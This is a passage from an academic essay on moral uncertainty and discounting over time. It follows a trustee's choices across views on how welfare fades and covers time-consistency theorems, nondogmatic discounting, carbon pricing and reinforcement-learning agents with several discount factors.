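Ownership is harder to do without. The loan is better on both views than an equal split in both periods, but so are many other plans, and many more are better on one view and worse on the other. The equal split is special only because each representative is assumed to own half. Among people, property can rest on work, need or agreement, and taking it wrongs the owner. None of this applies to a view in which a person has credence 0.5. Lloyd appeals to the experience of moral uncertainty, which he finds a bit like having parts of oneself pull in different directions. That may be an accurate description,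 but it doesn't show that each part has a right to a share.

Lloyd's treatment of broken agreements shows the limits of the comparison. Suppose the trustee ignores the loan today and gives the hospice only 50. Lloyd holds that the contract still determines what the trustee should do later, so in year 50 all the money should go to the wood. In his view, A's representative got what she bargained for, because she determined what the trustee *should* have done today, and the trustee can be blamed for not doing it. But the hospice gets 50 now and nothing later. If view A is true, that is worth 50, compared with 61 if no loan had been agreed, and being able to blame the trustee does little to make up for the loss.

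### When one view is right about very large stakes

Proportional division prevents a view with tiny credence from dominating a decision. If the trustee has a credence of one in a million in a view, she could allocate a millionth of her fund to it and otherwise ignore it, however high the stakes would be if it were true. But the view would get only that millionth even if it were correct.

The trustee can either help 2,000 people today or endow the clinic. With a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, the clinic is worth as much as helping 10,000 people today on view C, but less than helping 2,000 on views A and B. If she can also endow a smaller clinic with part of the money, then under proportional division she puts a fifth into the clinic and spends the rest now. This achieves the equivalent of helping 3,600 people out of a possible 10,000 if view C is right, and about 1,660 out of a possible 2,000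 if view A is right. On average over her three views, dividing the money is worth about 2,090 and putting it all into the clinic about 2,430.

The gap grows with the stakes. If the clinic were worth as much as helping a million people on view C, dividing would still give it only a fifth of the money, so about 800,000 people's worth of help would be lost if C is true. Trading doesn't help much, since the other representatives have no reason to give up more of today's money unless C's representative can offer them something in return.

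Lloyd replies that these sums make no sense, because nobody can compare amounts of value across moral theories. He points out that no exchange rate between average and total utilitarianism gives believable results in every case. He also rejects the assumption that saving a human matters equally whether or not animals count too, because one could just as well say that it matters more if only humans count. By the same reasoning, helping someone today might matter more on view A, where the distant future hardly counts, than on view C.

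His argument is strong for theories as different as average and total utilitarianism. It is weaker for the trustee's three views, which differ on only one issue. If she treats a benefit today as equal on all three, she has to accept that giving view C only a fifth of the fund loses something measurable. Proportional division suits her better where she can't make such a comparison, for example between the hospice and the wood.

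## Keeping a plan stable as the weights shift

The trustee's plans run for decades, and she or a successor can reopen them at any time. Suppose she now divides her credence equally between view A, on which the moral weight of welfare falls by 3% a year from the present, and view C, on which it never falls. Her fund can pay either for a project that will save 100 lives in year 100 or for one that will save 120 lives in year 130, and it can switch between them until year 100. Whenever she reconsiders, she averages the two views, treating a life saved on the date she reconsiders as equally important on both.

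| Date of decision | View | 100 lives in year 100 | 120 lives in year 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | A | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Today | C | 100 | 120 |
| Today | Average | 52.5 | 61.2 |
| Year 100 | A | 100 | 48.8 |
| Year 100 | C | 100 | 120 |
| Year 100 | Average | 100 | 84.4 |

Today she should plan to save the 120. In year 100, someone who does the same calculation with the same credences should save the 100 instead, although nobody has learned anything in the meantime.

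The ranking on each view never changes. On view A the earlier rescue is always about twice as good as the later one, and on view C the later one is always better by 20 lives. But if she calculates today, the difference on view A is equivalent to saving between two and three people now, and if she recalculates in year 100, it is equivalent to saving 51 people then. It passes 20 in about year 69, and from then on she should choose the earlier rescue, which saves 100 people. Her choice changes because she sets the views' units equal at a new date each time she recalculates, and a later date gives more weight to the difference on view A.

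### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Combining the views in a different way would not avoid the problem, on the definition of time consistency that Jackson and Yariv (2011) use in *Collective Dynamic Choice*. They studied people who share a single stream of benefits and who each discount it at a constant rate. They proved that if the rates differ, every efficient and non-dictatorial way of combining the people's scores is time-inconsistent. They mention that the "people" could be motives within one person. Moral views fit the set-up well, because they all rank the same plans.

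Efficiency here means that if one plan is better than another on every view, the trustee should choose the better one. She could hardly reject this requirement, since she would then sometimes choose a plan she is certain is worse.

A combination is dictatorial if its rankings always match one person's. For the trustee, that would mean deciding every question by a single view. Following the most credible view does this, and it never leads to a reversal while her credences stay the same. Someone who follows only view A will always plan to save the 100, and someone who follows only view C, the 120.

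Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency has two parts. Adding the same benefit to the start of two plans, and moving everything else back by one period, must not change their ranking. The ranking must also not depend on periods in which both plans produce the same benefits. The trustee violates the first part by ranking a rescue of 100 people now above a rescue of 120 in thirty years, but reversing the order if both rescues come a century later.

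The proof starts from the economist Tjalling Koopmans's result that a ranking with both features must discount at one constant rate. The trustee would therefore have to pick a rate. Suppose she picks 1.5%, halfway between the rates of her two views. Someone then offers her a change of plan that would help 20 more people today and 90 more in year 100, but 100 fewer in year 50.

- On view A, the change is worth 20 − 22.3 + 4.5, a gain of about 2.
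- On view C, it is worth 20 − 100 + 90, a gain of 10.
- At 1.5%, it is worth 20 − 47.2 + 20.1, a loss of about 7.

She would turn down a change that is an improvement on both views. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such a case for any rate that lies between the views' own rates and matches none of them. Rates outside that range fail more simply. If her rate were lower than every view's, for example, she would accept delays that are too long on all of them. So her rate has to be the rate of one of the views, and a similar construction shows that she must also agree with that view about how good each benefit is. (Their theorem covers only rates above zero, but giving view C a rate of 0.001% would bring it within the theorem and leave the trustee's reversal intact.)

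Voting doesn't help either. In the version of the article that they published in 2015, Jackson and Yariv report that non-dictatorial voting leads to intransitive choices. Suppose a person has equal credence in three views. On the first, only the present matters. On the second, a benefit loses half its weight with each period of delay, and on the third it loses none. She compares plans two at a time and picks whichever is more likely to be better. With figures that fit an example in the working paper, the plans produce these benefits:

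| Plan | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Score on view 1 | Score on view 2 | Score on view 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Q | 11 | 4 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| R | 12 | 4 | 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Q beats P on two of the three views, R beats Q on two, and P beats R on two. She could switch from P to Q to R and back to P without any time passing.

### The laboratory experiment

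Jackson and Yariv also tested how people combine other people's discount rates. In a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, 60 subjects each made 38 choices between two sets of payments to three other participants. The experimenters simulated the delay by reducing each payment by the amount a person with a given discount rate would have discounted it, so nobody had to wait for the money.

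In one choice, an immediate payment was worth 105 to each of the first two people in the group. A larger payment one period later was worth 32 to the first, who was very impatient, and 144 to the second, who was patient. A second choice delayed both payments by one period, so the earlier payment was worth 21 and 95 to them, and the later one 6 and 130. The third person got 80 in every case. The earlier payment has the higher total in the first choice and the later payment has the higher total in the second, so someone who adds up these values will switch, as more than a third of the subjects did.

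Across all choices of this kind, 75% of the 60 subjects tended to prefer the earlier payment when it was immediate and the later one when both were delayed. Of the others, only one was consistent, and the rest switched in the opposite direction or in both directions. Slightly under a third of all subjects chose as if they cared only about the total, while the others also tried to avoid unequal payments.

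Millner and Heal point out that none of the subjects chose a plan, received its first instalment and then chose again. The experiment shows that people rank two payments differently when both are further away, but it doesn't show that they would abandon a plan once it was under way. It is also weak evidence about moral uncertainty, because the subjects were dividing money among real people, and a wish to avoid inequality between people has no obvious counterpart when someone weighs moral views.

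### Keeping the original date

Millner and Heal's main objection is to the definition of time consistency in the theorem. They distinguish three properties that it runs together.

- Time consistency, in the ordinary sense, means that the best plan today will still be the best when the time comes to carry it out.
- Time invariance means that the rule for ranking plans is the same at every date of decision, relative to that date.
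- Stationarity means that, at any single date of decision, putting two plans off by the same period doesn't change their order.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's definition amounts to stationarity together with time invariance. Someone who gives weight to several discount rates can't have stationarity, so she can keep either time consistency or time invariance, but not both.

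To keep her plan stable, the trustee has to change the weights of her views as time passes. Millner and Heal prove that averaging is time-consistent only if the weight of view i at date τ is

wᵢ(τ) = wᵢ(0) × exp(−rᵢτ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(0) × exp(−rⱼτ)

where wᵢ(0) is its weight at the original date and rᵢ is its discount rate. View A's share of the say then falls from 50% today to 33% after 23 years, 18% after fifty and 4.7% after a hundred. In year 100, saving the 120 scores 116.6 and saving the 100 scores 100. The ratio between the two scores is the same as it was at the start, so she never has a reason to switch.

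This share shrinks because the trustee keeps the units equal at the original date instead of resetting them. In year 100 she still thinks view A is as likely to be right as view C.

When a claim fades from a fixed date, the two views' units should be set equal at that date. If judges in 1960 and 2026 are equally unsure whether the family's claim to its field fades, and both set the units equal at the seizure, they will rank any two plans for the field the same way without adjusting anything. The fading view has less influence in 2026 because, on that view, less of the claim remains.

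If fading starts from the present, the same procedure misrepresents view A. On that view, people in danger in year 100 will matter fully to whoever is deciding in year 100. Suppose a second fund opens that year, and its trustee has the same credences, evidence and two projects. The new trustee should save the 100, while the original trustee, still using weights from a century earlier, should save the 120. The only difference between them is when their funds opened, which doesn't affect how much anyone's life matters on either view. If the original trustee keeps her old weights anyway, her reason has to be that a stable plan is worth having.

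### Whether reversing is a mistake

People who change course for no new reason can end up worse off. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, uses this fact against Parfit's argument that a person could reasonably care less about her distant future because she will have fewer psychological connections to herself then. Ahmed replies that some connections, such as everyday memories, disappear quickly, while others, such as character traits, last. The person's concern for her future therefore combines several rates of decay. He argues that this mixture leaves her open to exploitation if she is equally patient at all times.

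In his example, a woman expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she considers a unit on Thursday worth 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, but on Tuesday she considers it worth only 0.2.

1. On Monday, someone offers her 30 more units on Thursday in return for 20 on Wednesday. She accepts, and now expects 40 and 90.
2. On Tuesday, someone offers her 10 more units on Wednesday in return for 40 on Thursday. She accepts again, and ends up with 50 on each day.

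She has lost 10 units on each day. Ahmed notes that she would accept both offers even if she knew about them in advance. If she turned down the first, she would still accept the second on Tuesday and end up with 70 and 20, which is worse than 50 and 50 by her standards on Monday.

Ahmed says that the argument applies to other mixtures of decay rates. The trustee's combined weight is such a mixture, though Ahmed doesn't discuss moral uncertainty. Suppose her fund is due to save 100 people in year 100 and another 100 in year 130. Today she would trade 50 of the earlier rescues for 52 additional later ones. In year 100 she would trade 60 of the later rescues for 43 immediate ones. The fund would then save 93 people in year 100 and 92 in year 130. Fifteen more people would die than under the original plan, and the outcome would be worse on both view A and view C.

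Lloyd, whose own profile with a floor produces reversals, argues that a sequence of duties can be inconsistent without anything being wrong with it. To make this believable, he imagines a man who always does what he ought to do and is setting up a charitable foundation. The man's wife is an archaeologist, and he wants the foundation to support a museum of ancient Mesopotamia that will show her discoveries. A reliable oracle tells him that she will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. Once he has remarried, his strongest duty will be to support his second wife's research. For now, his strongest duty is to his first wife, so he has some reason to write a charter that permanently commits the foundation to the museum, even though he knows this will stop him from doing what he ought to do later.

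The case is convincing, but the man in it loses one wife and marries another, and nothing comparable happens to the trustee as time passes. Lloyd could reply that the trustee's relationships change too, because he thinks closeness in time is itself a relationship, and the people in danger in year 100 will by then be the trustee's contemporaries.

Even if that reply works for Lloyd, it doesn't help the trustee. With a floor of 0.5, Lloyd's time profile would have the same shape as the trustee's combined weight, and someone who used it would switch projects in the same year. But Lloyd's reversal follows from a moral view, and if that view is true, switching is right. The trustee has no credence in any view on which switching is right. She should save the 100 all along on view A, and the 120 all along on view C. Her reversal comes entirely from how she combines the two views, so Ahmed's argument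 is a stronger objection to her than to Lloyd.

Lloyd's founder can also lose money by changing course. He might pay one lawyer to write an unbreakable charter and later pay another to break it, leaving less money for both the museum and the cancer research. This is a good reason for him to settle the matter early, but it doesn't show that either of his duties is unreal. Ahmed says only that exploitable preferences are inefficient and plausibly irrational.

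Ahmed considers one way for a person to escape exploitation, which is to grow more patient over time. In his example, at date t she values a benefit after a delay of T₂, relative to one after a shorter delay of T₁, at

(1 + t + T₁) / (1 + t + T₂)

This is a case of keeping the original date. Jackson and Yariv show that if discount factors (the fraction of its weight that a benefit keeps with each period of delay) are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the combined weight of a benefit after t periods is 1/(1 + t). Someone who starts with credences spread this way and then shifts her weights by Millner and Heal's formula will follow Ahmed's rule exactly. Ahmed finds the rule unsatisfactory because he sees no reason why the length of a person's past should affect how much she cares about her future. The same doubt arises about moral decisions in the case of the two trustees with different opening dates.

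### Binding, promising and renegotiating

The trustee could prevent a reversal by binding the fund now, perhaps through a contract that lets it pay only for the later project. By her present weights, saving 103 people in year 130 is as good as saving 100 in year 100, so she should be willing to bind the fund even if it then saves 104 people instead of 120.

The drawback is that the fund's plan can't change in light of new information. If someone found a much cheaper way to prevent the deaths in year 130, the contract would still require the old method. Lloyd suggests that his founder may do best to commit only some of the money to the museum and leave himself free to spend the rest.

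Binding the fund also favours whoever decides first. Binding gains the equivalent of saving about 9 people by today's weights, but loses the equivalent of saving about 16 by the weights of year 100. If fading starts from the present, today's trustee is no better placed to judge than the trustee in year 100. She can still argue for a binding decision on the grounds that carrying through either project is better than paying to change direction twice.

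A promise is more flexible because a large enough disaster would justify breaking it. Lloyd points out that his founder could promise his first wife that the money will always go to the museum. His later self would then have a duty to keep the promise, which might outweigh the duty to his second wife. The trustee can't promise anything to people who won't be born for a century, but she could make a promise to her donors or a partner charity. It would hold in year 100 if breaking it were worse than letting 16 people die. If her successor had only half her credence in the view that a promise still binds after a hundred years, breaking it would have to be twice as bad.

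The remaining possibility is to let each trustee decide afresh. Millner and Heal use a story about twins to show that this can be unfair. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. On their 60th birthday they inherit a cousin's fortune, which a planner divides equally between them. Ten years later Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A planner who ignores the past and gives the sisters the same weights at every date will take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this wrong, and they conclude that the weights should stay tied to the date of the inheritance.

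Their reasoning depends on Ada having already enjoyed her money. It applies to the trustee if a cause favoured by one view has received its share early, as the hospice does when it borrows from the wood. But in the choice between the two rescues, nobody receives anything before year 100. View A's weight would fall from 50% to below 5% without anyone having benefited from the higher weight, so the story of the twins gives no reason to keep the old weights in that case.

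Millner and Heal think that when a decision spans generations, the people alive at each point will usually compromise among their own opinions and ignore the weights that earlier generations used. Their example is a country that discovers a vast oil field. Each generation has to decide how much oil to extract, and some citizens care much more than others about later generations. Millner and Heal are predicting what these citizens will probably do, not defending it.

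The trustee should make the same kind of prediction about her successors. If she can neither bind the fund nor rely on a promise, she should expect it to save the 100 in year 100, whatever she plans today. Spending money now to keep the later project available would then be pointless. If reserving a site for it cost enough to save three people today, those three would die for a project the fund was never going to carry out.

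### Artificial agents with several discount factors

Computer scientists face the same problem when they design software to pursue several goals. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and its designers usually discount later rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained simple agents to act under moral uncertainty in small simulated worlds based on trolley problems. Their mathematics allows a different discount factor for each moral theory. But all their simulations were short, so they set every factor to 1, meaning no discounting, and the agents never had to combine a theory on which value fades with one on which it lasts.

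Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proved a result closely related to Jackson and Yariv's theorem for agents whose goals have different discount factors. Such an agent's combined reward can't depend only on its present situation and action. To be consistent, the agent has to keep some record of the past.

Pitis illustrates this with an agent that can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 and loses half its weight with each day of delay, while work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth. The best plan is to play once and then work every day after that, which is worth 3.20 in total, compared with 3.00 for working every day from the start. So the agent plays today and intends to start work tomorrow. The next day it does the same calculation and plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is worth only 1.00.

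His solution is to multiply each goal's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one day of play, the weight of play falls to 0.5 and the weight of work to 0.9, and the agent starts working. Millner and Heal derived the same adjustment. The agent needs to store only one extra number for each goal.

Pitis doesn't think an agent should do this forever, because its preferences on the first day would control all its later choices. He proposes a compromise called *historical discounting*, in which the agent moves its weights part of the way back towards their original values after each step. If the trustee moved hers back by 1% a year, view A would have about 21% of the weight in year 100, and the later rescue would still be better, by 105 to 100. At 2% a year, view A would have about 29%, and the earlier rescue would be better by less than one life. She would still need a reason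 to prefer one rate to the other.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute the best plan for an agent that serves several people with different discount factors. In its example, two people own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. An expansion would cost each owner $1 million once and raise each one's income to $6 million a year. The owner with a discount factor of 2/3 would expand at once, while the owner with a discount factor of 1/3 would never expand. The sum of their discounted incomes is highest if they wait two years and then expand.

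Bahmani and colleagues prove that the agent can carry out such a plan knowing only its present situation and how many steps have gone by. After enough steps, it can do what is best for the most patient person and consider the others only to break ties. A computer can find the plan efficiently unless two of the discount factors are almost equal. In one problem with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, the calculation had to extend 762 steps ahead. Without a step counter, the agent may miss the best plan, and finding the best plan that doesn't use one is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

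The counter does the same job as the trustee's original date. If the hotel's agent reset its counter every year, it would always conclude that the hotel should wait two more years, and the hotel would never expand. The owners' combined discounted income would be $13.5 million instead of $14.1 million. The same would happen if the owners replaced the agent each year with a new one that started counting from zero.

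## Allowing for later changes in one's moral views

The trustee has mostly kept the same credences in views A, B and C throughout her plans, but she will probably revise them over several decades. Whether this should affect what she does today depends on why her views would change.

### Learning and drift

A change of view is *learning* if it comes from something that bears on which view is true, such as a good argument or a new experience of what is at stake. It is *drift* if it comes from something else, such as fatigue or a wish to fit in with new colleagues. Unlike drift, learning leaves a person with a better-supported view.

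Someone who thinks she will learn more can't expect her credence in a view to rise or fall on average. Suppose the trustee has credence 0.5 in view A and expects a year of reading to leave her at either 0.8 or 0.2. She must think these results equally likely, because if she thought 0.8 more likely, she would already have reason to raise her credence. So the prospect of learning doesn't change how she should weigh the views in a decision she has to make now, and it matters only if she can put off part of the decision.

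Drift can be predictable. For example, the trustee may be fairly sure that ten years of urgent appeals from hospitals will draw her towards view A, whether or not view A is true. This prediction, like other forecasts of what people will care about, is not evidence for view A.

In practice the two are hard to tell apart. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that a person estimate her chance of changing her mind from how often past study changed it. They consider the objection that such changes show overconfidence, not learning. They reply that self-interest and conformity also make people change their minds too little, and that anyone who studies moral philosophy meets more arguments than she otherwise would. But more arguments help only if the selection is balanced, and the philosophical literature on discounting contains far more arguments against it than for it. The trustee would do better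 to count only the past changes for which she can still give a good reason.

### Planners who may change their minds

Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, studies planners who each favour one theory of how to weigh welfare over time but admit that they may later favour another. They also include what their later selves will value in what they value now. He calls such planners *nondogmatic*. If they look only one year ahead at a time, their values follow this equation:

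Vᵢ(τ) = Uᵢ(τ) + βᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × Vⱼ(τ + 1)

Here Vᵢ(τ) is the value of a plan to a planner who holds view i in year τ, and Uᵢ(τ) is the value, on that view, of what happens during the year. The yearly discount factor on view i is βᵢ, and the chance that she will hold view j next year is wᵢⱼ. A planner who was certain of her view would judge next year by Vᵢ alone, but a nondogmatic planner averages Vⱼ over all the views she might hold by then, weighting each by wᵢⱼ.

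Suppose a planner holds either view A or view C and has a 2.5% chance of switching each year, so she changes her mind about once every forty years. Applying the equation year after year shows that the weight of year t's welfare today is an average over all possible histories of her opinions. In each history, that welfare loses 3% of its weight for every year before t in which she holds view A, and nothing for every year in which she holds view C.

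| Years from now | Certain of A | Certain of C | Holds A, may switch | Holds C, may switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

If two planners are certain of their views, the weights they give to welfare in a hundred years differ by a factor of 20, but this falls to 1.8 if they may change their views. Whichever view a planner starts with, she expects to have held much the same mixture of views by the distant future, so both planners end up lowering the weight on future welfare at the same rate, 1.09% a year. But the planner who starts with view C expects to hold it for more of the early years, so she always gives distant welfare about 1.8 times as much weight as the other planner does.

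To prove the general result, Millner arranges the products βᵢ × wᵢⱼ in a square matrix. Looking t years ahead means raising this matrix to the power t. If all the matrix's entries are positive, the entries of its powers eventually all shrink by the same factor each year. That factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ, and the long-run rate is −ln λ. In the example, λ is 0.989. The planners reach the same long-run rate even if they disagree about how fast welfare fades, how to measure it and how likely they are to change their minds.

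The discount rate for money also depends on growing wealth. If consumption keeps growing, the planners agree in the long run on the lowest value any of them gives to μ, the Ramsey rule's moral term for growing wealth. Their rate of pure time preference is instead a mixture of all their views.

Millner used 173 answers from the survey by Drupp and colleagues to test how quickly experts would come to agree. *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, an earlier version of the work, found that disagreement about the discount rate fell more than eightfold beyond fifty years, even if each expert gave 90% of the weight to her own view. But the online appendix, *Non-dogmatic Social Discounting*, shows that much of this rapid agreement is about growing wealth. Nearly all the disagreement that remains after fifty years is about pure time preference. The trustee counts people helped, not pounds, so for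 her the agreement would come more slowly than the eightfold fall suggests.

### Why the long-run rate is not the lowest one

When the trustee averaged her views with fixed credences, the long-run rate was zero, the lowest rate among those views. Here it is 1.09%, even though view C is still possible.

Ordinary averaging and Millner's model differ in how long a view stays in force. Under ordinary averaging, view C applies to every future year, so its share of the combined weight never shrinks through fading. In Millner's model, a planner who holds view C may later leave it. The chance that a planner who starts with view C has never left it is about 8% after a century and 0.6% after two, so the histories in which welfare keeps its full weight become too rare to dominate the average.

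| Chance of switching each year | Long-run rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.70% |
| 2.5% | 1.09% |
| 10% | 1.40% |
| 50% | 1.49% |

Millner proves that as the weight on other views falls to zero, the agreed rate approaches the lowest rate among the views. When planners change views often, it approaches the ordinary average, which is about 1.5% in this example. Millner also shows that when planners' views differ only in patience, greater disagreement lowers the agreed rate. Rates of 0 and 3% give an agreed rate of 1.09%, while rates of 1% and 2%, which have the same average, give 1.45%.

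A possible change of mind raises the agreed rate only if the trustee could abandon every view she comes to hold. Suppose instead that she expects to find out in ten years, once and for all, whether view A or view C is true, and gives each an even chance. She will then hold one of them permanently, so her long-run rate is zero again.

That assumption fits drift much better than learning. Someone who was learning would expect to change her mind less often as her evidence accumulated. But Millner shows that planners who use the same rule at every date can forecast their own opinions consistently only if the chances of switching never change. After several centuries, a planner in the example is equally likely to hold A or C, regardless of which is true.

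Millner and Heal report that nondogmatic discounting and two other methods all favour very low long-run rates. For nondogmatic planners, the low rate results from the lowest value of μ, so this finding gives little support to a low rate of fading. Nondogmatic discounting can give the distant future much less weight than averaging does. If credence is split evenly between views A and C, averaging gives welfare in five hundred years a weight of about 0.5. If the trustee is instead equally likely to start with either view and has a 2.5% chance of switching each year, the weight is about 0.004.

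### The price of carbon

Jaakkola and Millner (2022), in *Nondogmatic Climate Policy*, calculated the social cost of carbon that such planners would recommend. They sorted the 173 survey answers into ten groups and had a planner from each group set policy in a simplified version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. Each planner could later switch to another group's view, and was more likely to switch to a common view than to a rare one.

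| Average time between changes of view | Cost per tonne of carbon dioxide | Leaving out the most extreme tenth of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $3 to $459 | $13 to $459 |
| 40 years | $27 to $126 | $68 to $126 |
| 10 years | $46 to $96 | $76 to $96 |

If planners allow for one change in their moral views every forty years, the highest recommendation is 4.6 times the lowest, instead of about 150 times. The planner who recommended $459 lowers her figure, partly because she discounts little for growing wealth now and expects to discount more for it later. Very impatient planners raise theirs.

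Being open to changing one's moral views doesn't always reduce disagreement. Jaakkola and Millner point out that two planners with different values may happen to recommend the same cost while they are certain of their views, but different costs once both allow for a change of mind.

It is also unclear how much openness to assume. Jaakkola and Millner chose forty years as a reasonable figure, not as an estimate of how often economists change their minds. The planners agree partly because they all expect to move among the same survey answers, so if more impatient economists had replied, all ten planners would have given more weight to impatience. The narrower range is good evidence that much of the dispute depends on how certain each side is, but it doesn't show that the true cost lies between $27 and $126.

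### Why defer to a later self?

A planner could admit that her values may change without giving the new ones any weight. For example, if someone learned that an illness would make her indifferent to other people's pain, she wouldn't start caring less about their pain today.

Nondogmatic planners do something like this. Suppose the trustee holds view C and can save 100 people now or 120 in thirty years. On view C, the later rescue is better by 20 lives. But if she has a 2.5% chance each year of switching between C and A, the later 120 lives count as almost exactly 100, and she has no clear preference. Her preference changes because she predicts that she may believe view A for some of the next thirty years, not because she has found a flaw in view C. If view C is true, her believing otherwise doesn't make anyone's life matter less.

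It would make sense for the trustee to defer to her later self if that self knew more, but her present credences should already reflect what she expects to learn. She also has no reason to let drift in her moral views change how she weighs welfare.

The approach is easier to defend for people who don't think they are estimating a moral truth. Such a planner might count her later selves' values because they are hers, which is Pettigrew's reason for giving weight to past and future selves. Millner's earlier version used much the same equations, but the weights represented the respect that experts owed to one another's opinions rather than the chances of changing one's mind. The aim was to prevent anyone from imposing her own view on the rest. That is a decent principle for a public official, but it concerns who should have a say, and the trustee can't use it to find out whether welfare loses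 moral significance over time.

Deferring does have one practical advantage. Jaakkola and Millner show that their planners are time-consistent, even though their values change. Today's planner wants her later self to act on whatever view she then holds, so she has no reason to bind that later self. This removes the conflict that led the trustee to consider contracts and promises, but only because today's planner has agreed in advance to whatever her later self wants.

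### Paying for a better view

If a person would change her moral views by learning something, that information may be worth a sacrifice to obtain. MacAskill and colleagues value moral information the way decision theorists value a weather forecast. Its value is the expected choiceworthiness of the decision she would make with it, minus that of the decision she would make without it.

They imagine the head of a foundation who has $10 million to spend on either bed nets or campaigns to free hens from cages. The nets would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life. She has credence 0.99 that keeping hens out of cages has no value, and 0.01 that doing so for one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. In the second case, the campaigns are worth 3.8 million healthy human years. Their expected value is therefore 38,000 years, so without more information she should buy nets.

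An answer that was certain to be right would change her decision only if it favoured the hens. There is a 1% chance of that, and the change would gain 3.7 million years, so the answer is worth 37,000 years on average. She should spend up to 27% of a fixed budget on it. If the answer would be right only 90% of the time, she should spend up to 18.5%, and if it would be right 75% of the time, only up to 2.9%. At 70% it is worth nothing, because she would buy nets whatever the answer was.

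### What waiting costs a short-lived value

The foundation spends money to get its answer, whereas the trustee may have to wait for hers, and her moral views differ on how bad waiting is.

Suppose she can give £100,000 either to the hospice, which only view A favours, or to the ancient wood, which only view C favours. Her credence is 0.6 in A and 0.4 in C. The money earns no interest, and a gift today to the right cause scores 100 on either view. Giving to the hospice now has an average score of 60. If she waits T years for a certain answer and then gives to the right cause, the average is

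0.6 × 100 × exp(−0.03T) + 0.4 × 100

| Years until the answer | Score if A is true | Score if C is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 74 | 100 | 84 |
| 20 | 55 | 100 | 73 |
| 37 | 33 | 100 | 60 |
| 50 | 22 | 100 | 53 |

She should wait if the answer will come within about 37 years. If her credence in view A were 0.9, she should wait no more than about four years. The less reliable the answer, the less time she should wait for it. To justify a ten-year wait, the answer has to be right at least 71% of the time.

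The delay causes a loss only on view A. If the trustee's credence were evenly split, giving to either cause now would score 50, and waiting would score more than 50 however long it took. The arithmetic is correct, since on view C the wood's claim can wait. But waiting is not neutral, because it gives up the chance to help patients who are dying this year.

The bias is stronger if nobody knows when the answer will come. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 again, and a 2% chance of an answer each year, waiting for as long as it takes scores 64, so the trustee should wait. Because view A measures fading from the present, she faces the same calculation every year and keeps waiting, for fifty years on average. But if she plans to give the money to the hospice after ten years without an answer, waiting scores 53, and she should give it now.

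The case for waiting therefore depends on answers that may take generations to arrive, and a gift made then counts as much as one made today only under view C. The case also fails if the fund has a one-in-five-hundred chance each year of losing the money before the answer comes, because waiting then scores 59 and the hospice should get the money now.
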